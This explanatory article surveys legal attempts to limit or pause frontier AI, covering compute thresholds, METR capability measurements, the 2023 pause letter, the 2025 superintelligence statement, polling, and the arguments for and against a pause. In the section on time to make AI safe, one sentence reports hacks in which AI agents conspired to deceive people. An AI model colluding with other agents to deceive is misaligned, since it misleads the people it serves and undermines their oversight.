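# Limiting or Pausing Frontier AI by Law: the 2023 Open Letter, the EU AI Act and What Followed

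## What a law can limit: training, release and use

Limiting or pausing frontier AI means slowing, suspending or forbidding parts of the development and use of the most capable AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, though each law defines the threshold differently. The current attempts began in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training. Since then, the European Union has passed its AI Act, several US states have passed laws on frontier models, members of Congress have introduced bills, AI companies have called for a slowdown of their own, and campaigners and researchers have drafted treaties.

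These measures apply at different stages. There are many steps between manufacturing the chips and someone using the model, and a law can set limits at any of them.

### From chips to users

To train a frontier model, a developer buys or rents tens of thousands of specialized chips and runs them in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Governments can restrict the sale of the chips, refuse building permits or cap the power supply. Large data centers are hard to hide, which makes them easier to inspect. But the machines that train frontier models are also used to answer customers' questions and run drug-discovery software, and a halt to new construction leaves existing data centers running.

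Training uses the hardware to produce a model. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and is adjusted toward whatever scored well. This teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. A law can forbid training above a certain size, or require notice before it begins. Such a limit applies before a dangerous ability exists, so the regulator must judge a model that nobody has tested.

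The developer's staff then use the new model before the public does, sometimes for months, to write code, run experiments and prepare its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this stage, although an unreleased model can speed up research, damage the company's own computers or be stolen. To cover it, lawmakers could require reports on internal models or a minimum of human involvement in AI research.

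A law can also limit a model's release. Most developers sell access to a model that stays on their own servers, so they can withdraw it. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced. Anyone can then copy them, and a later order can't recall every copy. Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company first makes a system or model available in the EU, which the Act calls "placing on the market". Such rules let a government that controls a large market impose conditions on laboratories abroad.

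Finally, other people use the model. An employer might use it to sort job applications, for example, or a police force to search for a face. Article 5 of the AI Act forbids certain uses regardless of the underlying model.

Where a law should intervene depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A ban on one use can stop an employer from abusing the technology while leaving other uses legal. It does not address the fear that developers will build a system they cannot control, because such a system would already exist before anyone used it. People with that fear want limits on training or on the chips it requires, and they accept that these limits will also stop a lot of harmless work.

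### Training compute

A limit on training needs some way to tell a frontier model from the thousands of smaller ones. Many laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods of a research group that tracks AI, gives the usual calculation:

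training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. The run would take about 10^26 FLOP, which several laws use as a compute threshold, the amount above which a duty or limit applies. That is some 12,000 times the 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP that Epoch AI calculates for a 2020 image model, which took 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip.

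The other common method doesn't require information about the hardware. For a language model, the total number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of text fragments it reads in training, counting repeats. For each fragment, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16 trillion fragments also takes about 10^26 operations.

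Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Outsiders find it harder to estimate. For models whose makers disclose little, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the true figure may be as much as 31 times higher or lower than Epoch AI's estimate. If the estimate for such a model were 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so a regulator could not tell from it whether the model had passed even a threshold of 10^25. In practice the law depends on the developer's own records. Lawmakers also have to decide whether to count compute used for later fine-tuning, which Epoch AI records in a separate column. As methods improve, developers can also train more capable models below a fixed threshold. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP.

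### What the models can do, and how fast that changes

The time horizon is the best-known measure of what a model can do, as opposed to the compute that went into it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and a curve through the results gives the chance of success at each task length, measured by the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine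 learning and cybersecurity, and the people METR times are new to each one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful, though the newest models came much closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's researchers examined Anthropic from inside for *Independent Assessment of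 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main finding, as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also finds the step from 3 to 30 minutes much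 easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more basic objection concerns the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes self-contained technical tasks with clear answers well, but whether messy work follows at the same speed is still disputed.

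Even with that discount, the rate matters to anyone drafting a law. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizon grows a little over threefold in six months, so a six-month pause could prevent at most that much growth, and only if it stopped all progress. At the same rate, if a statute took two years to get from first draft to first enforcement, models' time horizons would be about a hundred times longer by then.

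### Kinds of limit

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely, sometimes with exceptions. A pause, or moratorium, halts an activity until a set date or until some condition is met. A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it, as with the sale of a new medicine, and the developer has to make the case that it is safe.

A conditional halt reverses that burden. Work continues until someone finds a stated danger or a measurement reaches a stated level, and then it must stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of this in November 2026. According to Kaplan, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models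 improve. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could stay within a limit based on loss alone and still make its model much stronger in that stage. The companies call their general aim "pacing", which means slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping it.

A transparency duty obliges a developer to publish its safety plans, report accidents or let inspectors in. It does not itself stop training, release or use, but it gives others the evidence they need for a stronger measure. Anthropic already voluntarily publishes some figures on the share of its research that AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. But a company that discloses voluntarily can choose what to withhold. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to redact, and it removed most of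 the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A law requiring disclosure would have to specify who may see such material and whether protecting a trade secret is a good enough reason to withhold it.

### Kinds of instrument

The legal force of a limit depends on the instrument that sets it. An open letter binds nobody, not even its signatories. A company can drop its own pledge whenever it wishes, although a regulator or investor may be able to sue over a false public promise. A statute binds everyone within the legislature's territory and is backed by fines or court orders. In the United States, Congress can override the states. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in all 27 member states without a vote in their parliaments. A treaty binds only the countries that join it. Most of them then need domestic laws to make companies obey,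 and all of them need a way to verify that the others comply.

An open letter can address every AI laboratory in the world but cannot compel any of them to act. A state law is binding, but only within its own jurisdiction. A treaty among all the countries with frontier laboratories would be binding and cover all of those laboratories, but it is by far the hardest of these instruments to obtain.

### Five questions for every case

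Names are a poor guide to what a measure does. A "moratorium" with a condition that nobody can meet works as a ban, and a "ban" with enough exceptions may work as a license. Five questions get behind the label:

1. What does the measure limit: chips, training, internal use, release or a particular use?
2. What triggers it: a date, an amount of compute, a test result, an accident?
3. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
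4. Who enforces it, and with what penalty?
5. How does it end?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public safety pledge, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs. This is about as definite as such a trigger gets, but judgments still differ on whether it has been met. In a stock-market filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment, read the public version and judged that the company had already crossed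 it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the unredacted evidence and can revise the policy, whose latest version took effect only in July 2026.

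## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

The campaign for a pause began with a two-page open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and became public about a week later. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from new technology. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

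The signatories argued that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

### What the signatories asked for

The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. The pause would have affected only the few developers able to go beyond GPT-4.

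The pause was to last "at least 6 months", with no upper limit and no test for when to resume. Three weeks later the institute published a companion paper for governments. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the same pause as lasting until the labs had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could have taken years. People could therefore support the letter with quite different pauses in mind.

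The letter also called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but it did not explain how anyone would verify this. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly, but named no government, law or deadline.

The letter called for labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and for independent auditors to check them. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. A footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as precedent, but those require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test to pass. The letter also called for developers to help governments set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, label AI-generated material and decide who is liable when AI does harm.

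*Policymaking in the Pause* turned this list into seven recommendations. Under the most far-reaching, developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power, chip sellers and cloud companies would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. Independent auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release. The models' developers would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The remaining recommendations cover national AI agencies, watermarks for tracing leaked models, public money for safety research and standards for AI-generated content. The institute conceded that governments might not manage all of this in six months, but argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still" while they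 laid the foundations.

### Who signed, and why

The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It also includes Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

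Business Insider reported 1,125 signatures in the first days. The institute had 27,565 by May 5, 2023, and more than 30,000 by September, when it published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The latest figure, in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, is over 33,700. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) counts more than 50,000 in the first two months, nearly twice the institute's May figure, perhaps because it included signatures that the institute had not yet checked. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the letter had leaked before its launch and pranksters had added names, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

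Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, wrote to 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. Thirty-seven responded, 21 of them in interviews. Almost none had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents thought development was moving too fast and wanted to tell developers, regulators and the public so. Some also hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

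The signatories in the sample agreed on little about what should happen next beyond the need for some regulation. One thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, while another did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. The sample, from a course paper, was small and self-selected, so its proportions cannot be projected onto all 30,000 signatories. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that everyone who signed wanted or expected a halt.

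### Objections to the letter

The limit was vague. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute replied that training compute is a good proxy for a model's power and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so setting the threshold at GPT-4's actual level would have required the company's help. Later laws avoid this problem by using round numbers as thresholds.

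No one had the power to enforce the pause, either. The institute believed that the labs would like to pause but that each kept going for fear of falling behind, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure. But this works only if each lab can see that the others have stopped. *Policymaking in the Pause* proposed tools such as chips that report large training runs and government monitoring of data centers, but these were very unlikely to be ready within six months.

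The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists there agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after a voluntary halt that researchers in the field had called themselves. But the people in charge of the largest AI training runs did not sign the 2023 letter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In his TIME article of March 29, 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wrote that making it safe could take thirty years or more, and that humanity would not survive a failed first attempt to try again.

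Yudkowsky therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. The institute accepted that the work would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help build the political will for it. A six-month pause would achieve little if the research takes thirty years, but it might have been more useful for showing that competitors can stop at all. Yudkowsky, too, thought it better than no moratorium.

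Other critics thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Four of that paper's authors responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023), accusing the institute of spreading fear about imaginary "digital minds" while real companies exploited workers, took other people's data, filled the world with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

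The institute replied that people can worry about both kinds of harm, and pointed to its support for the EU AI Act. The critics exaggerated in claiming that the letter addressed none of the present harms, since it mentions propaganda and calls for watermarking, which they endorsed. But a halt to training larger models would have left existing products in use, and those products caused most of the harms the critics listed.

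The pause would also have mainly affected one company, OpenAI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post about the letter, argues that the pause would have given OpenAI's competitors, some of which employed signatories, time to catch up. The institute's own figures support this. *Policymaking in the Pause* includes an estimate that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, so other labs could have continued for some time before reaching the limit.

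Much of the suspicion centered on Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and whose foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million. In July 2023 he announced a competing company, xAI. But Musk's interests are little evidence of the motives of academics such as Bengio and Russell. When asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, the institute answered that six months was too short for that. This is plausible for a six-month pause, but less so for the longer one the institute also had in mind.

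### What the labs and governments did

No laboratory announced a pause. *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, which the institute published on May 30, 2023, saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic and Meta released new models in July.

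The heads of the labs were willing to sign a different statement, which did not call for a halt to any work. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the one-sentence statement, published on May 30, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

Governments did more, though none imposed a moratorium. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose "foundation models" to the draft AI Act. In July seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as having outsiders test their models before release. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI under Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, and prepared an international summit for November. It is hard to know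 how much of this was due to the letter, because the EU had been working on its act since 2021 and ChatGPT had already drawn governments' attention to AI.

Campaign groups took up the demand for a halt. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organizes protests and lobbies for an international agreement to stop training the most powerful systems. A smaller American group, StopAI, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

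### The 2025 call for a prohibition

The institute tried again with a one-sentence statement on October 22, 2025, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again. New signatories included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the total at more than 50,000 signatories.

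| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training | Development in general |
| Trigger | A system "more powerful than GPT-4" | Superintelligence |
| Who decides | Not stated | Scientists and the public, through no named body |
| Who enforces | The labs, then governments | Not stated |
| How it ends | After at least six months | When both conditions hold |

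The 2023 limit lay just above an existing model, so a leading lab would have crossed it with its next large training run. The 2025 limit applied to superintelligence, which did not yet exist. Companies could have continued for the time being, but a regulator would have had to judge in advance which training run might produce superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence was also unsettled. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has "most" instead. Many systems could meet the second definition but not the first, so the wording could decide when the prohibition took effect.

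Russell said in the press release that the proposed "prohibition" was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, it would be a ban for as long as scientists disagreed about safety, and nobody has specified how much agreement would be enough to lift it.

### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

The demand for "strong public buy-in" makes opinion polls relevant to the argument. Alongside the statement, the institute released its own survey of 2,000 US adults, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). After reading short descriptions of the key terms, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% favored "slow, heavily regulated" development. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that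 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, a figure that seems to include everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible".

Support for a halt is lower when people can choose a slowdown instead. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave US adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. In addition, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and most preferred safety measures to either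 an outright ban or no rules.

Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support for a bill that combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since people asked about a single proposal may support it even if they would choose something milder when given the option.

Answers about speed alone have been steadier:

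- **August 2023:** 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute that appears in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).
- **December 2025:** 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*.
- **February 2026:** 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).
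- **October 2026:** 64% of Americans answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" in an AP-NORC poll, the subject of Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown between the last two polls, but the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans held that view.

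## The arguments for and against a pause

Most people in those polls wanted AI to slow down, but people who fear advanced AI disagree about whether a pause would make the public safer. Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that researchers worried about human extinction had for years dismissed slowing the technology almost without discussion. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on a pause. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

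### Time to make AI safe

Safety research, laws and the agencies that enforce them take years to develop, while AI capabilities double in months. If the safeguards have to be ready before the dangerous systems are, developers must slow down. Grace made this argument before the open letter appeared, and thinks that even a year or two of delay could be worth a huge effort. In that time, some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion might change, as it did within weeks in February 2020 at the start of the covid pandemic.

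Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a contribution to the forum's debate, that time alone is of little use. Belrose thinks researchers make progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, by trying ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, they had no general-purpose model to try ideas on, and Belrose considers the theories of those years mostly useless and sometimes misleading. In Belrose's view, a pause would bring back those conditions by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered well aligned already.

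That objection is weaker now than it was in 2023. A pause today would leave researchers with much stronger models, which have many problems to fix. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) mentions a series of recent hacks in which AI agents showed that they can conspire to deceive people.

Belrose's point still matters for when to pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for pausing late. He expects only moderate safety progress until developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Researchers could then study the real system, and he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. He therefore concludes that a pause would work best after AGI exists but before its wide release, and would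 often last between a few months and a few years. An earlier pause might also use up the public's patience, so that people refuse a second one when it matters more.

A pause would be difficult because a company would have to hold back the most valuable product ever made while its competitors caught up. Its staff would also be tempted to use the system, and a halt on release alone would allow them to.

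### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When it is unclear whether pausing AI or not pausing it would be the mistake, it seems better for governments to risk the mistake they can reverse. If they pause and the danger turns out to be small, they can lift the pause and the benefits arrive late, but nobody can correct the error if they do not pause and AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown relies on this reasoning. Grace makes the milder argument that slowing a dangerous technology is good on most assumptions, while racing to build it first is good only on a few specific ones and terrible if they are wrong.

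A delay cannot be undone for people who die during it, and a pause may last longer than its supporters intended. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) writes that some past moratoriums ended quickly, such as the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA research and the 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Lawmakers turned others into indefinite bans. Barnett thinks that campaigning for a pause in general terms makes an indefinite pause more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good.

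Grace finds it hard to take seriously the idea that AI research might never restart, but one of Grace's own examples gives some reason to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year. Grace cites the ban as evidence that societies often hold back valuable technologies, but it is equally good evidence that they can do so for thirty years with terrible consequences.

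A pause needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that defines what success would be enough to end it. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can use the time to prepare for rapid development afterward. Finke prefers a fixed period during which a new organization works out the conditions for resuming.

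### Competition between developers

The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that each lab keeps going for fear of falling behind. If so, a rule that bound all the labs would let each do what it wanted, which is to slow down without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case for a joint slowdown in September 2026. Garekar reports that Amodei said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

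Grace tests the idea with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything, which costs them ten units each. The expected payoffs for one player are:

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
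| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by doing what the other does. A race is therefore stable, and a pause is also stable as long as each player can see that the other is keeping to it.

The result changes with the chance of disaster, *p*. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* and holding back brings −10, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. Below 45%, each player builds whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. An agreement in that range needs inspections and penalties because each player gains by cheating. Above 90%, neither player wants to build, and good information is enough to stop them.

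Grace cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. With these payoffs, that is far below the 45% threshold, so cheating is the better choice. But the payoffs are invented, as Grace stresses, and extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If it counted as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 8%, in the middle of the researchers' range. Nobody knows the real numbers, so nobody can say whether trust could end the race between AI companies or only force could.

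David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, disputes that companies need a common rule. In a reply to Amodei, he wrote that companies frightened by their unreleased models should slow down, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that slowing down is in their own interest, since a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack may have to pay for the damage. Liability gives a company a good reason to withhold a product that could ruin it, but does much less to change the lowest payoff on Grace's scale, the −10 for a player who holds back while the other builds.

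### Putting numbers on a delay

Much of the dispute fits into one inequality. A delay is worthwhile if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake > benefits forgone

Under the assumptions below, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost only if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. By Bostrom's figure, 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose 31 million lives. The calculation counts only the eight billion people alive now. If safety work during that year cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average. If developers abroad carried on regardless and the chance fell only to 9.9%, the delay would save 8 million, fewer than it lost.

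The result depends just as much on the other inputs. New medicines need clinical trials and factories, so AI might prevent far fewer deaths in its first year. If it prevented 3 million, even the leaky pause would be worthwhile. Someone who also counts future generations will put such a high value on avoiding catastrophe that the benefits lost to a pause hardly matter. That person should support almost any pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe and oppose one that raises it even slightly.

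Bostrom makes the most detailed case for speed, considering only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom estimates that they could expect 1,400 if superintelligence cured aging. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people longer lives on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

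Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of assumptions, including these:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
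| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. The delays are longest when safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

These results depend heavily on a simplification. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to match the 40 years they have left. But 62 million deaths a year is only about 0.8% of the world's population, a third of Bostrom's rate, because most people alive today will die decades from now. In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls each year by more than the chance of dying that year before a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, it falls by 2 percentage points in the first year. At Bostrom's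 death rate, the chance of dying before a successful launch is also 2 points (2.5% of 80%), so the wait is short. At the real death rate, that chance is about 0.6 points, and waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 7%. That takes ten years, or slightly less if one allows for people growing older in the meantime, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

The choice of whom to count matters even more. Bostrom warns at the start of the paper that it leaves out other important factors, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Even among people alive today, the old and the sick have reason to want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. The people who make the decision may also weigh the risk differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity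 as a whole, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Economic growth may also make the world safer. Bostrom summarizes a 2020 model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later developed it with Philip Trammell. In the model, humanity is in a dangerous period because it can already build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can shorten that period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first. This is a good argument against slowing the economy in general, but a weaker one against pausing frontier AI, because a pause would hold back one technology that may itself be among the worst dangers, and people could keep getting richer with the AI they have.

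Some of the medical benefits might survive a pause, too. Grace expects that specialized biology AI without general abilities could do a lot for medicine and longevity, and that moving effort away from general systems might even speed up that progress.

### Compute overhang

During a pause, chip factories keep running. If developers cannot use the new chips for larger training runs, computing power builds up, and they can use all of it at once when the pause ends. Belrose thinks this "compute overhang" would make AI more dangerous than steady progress would, because safety depends on learning from each model before the next, slightly stronger one arrives. After a sudden jump, there might be no time to notice a fault and correct it.

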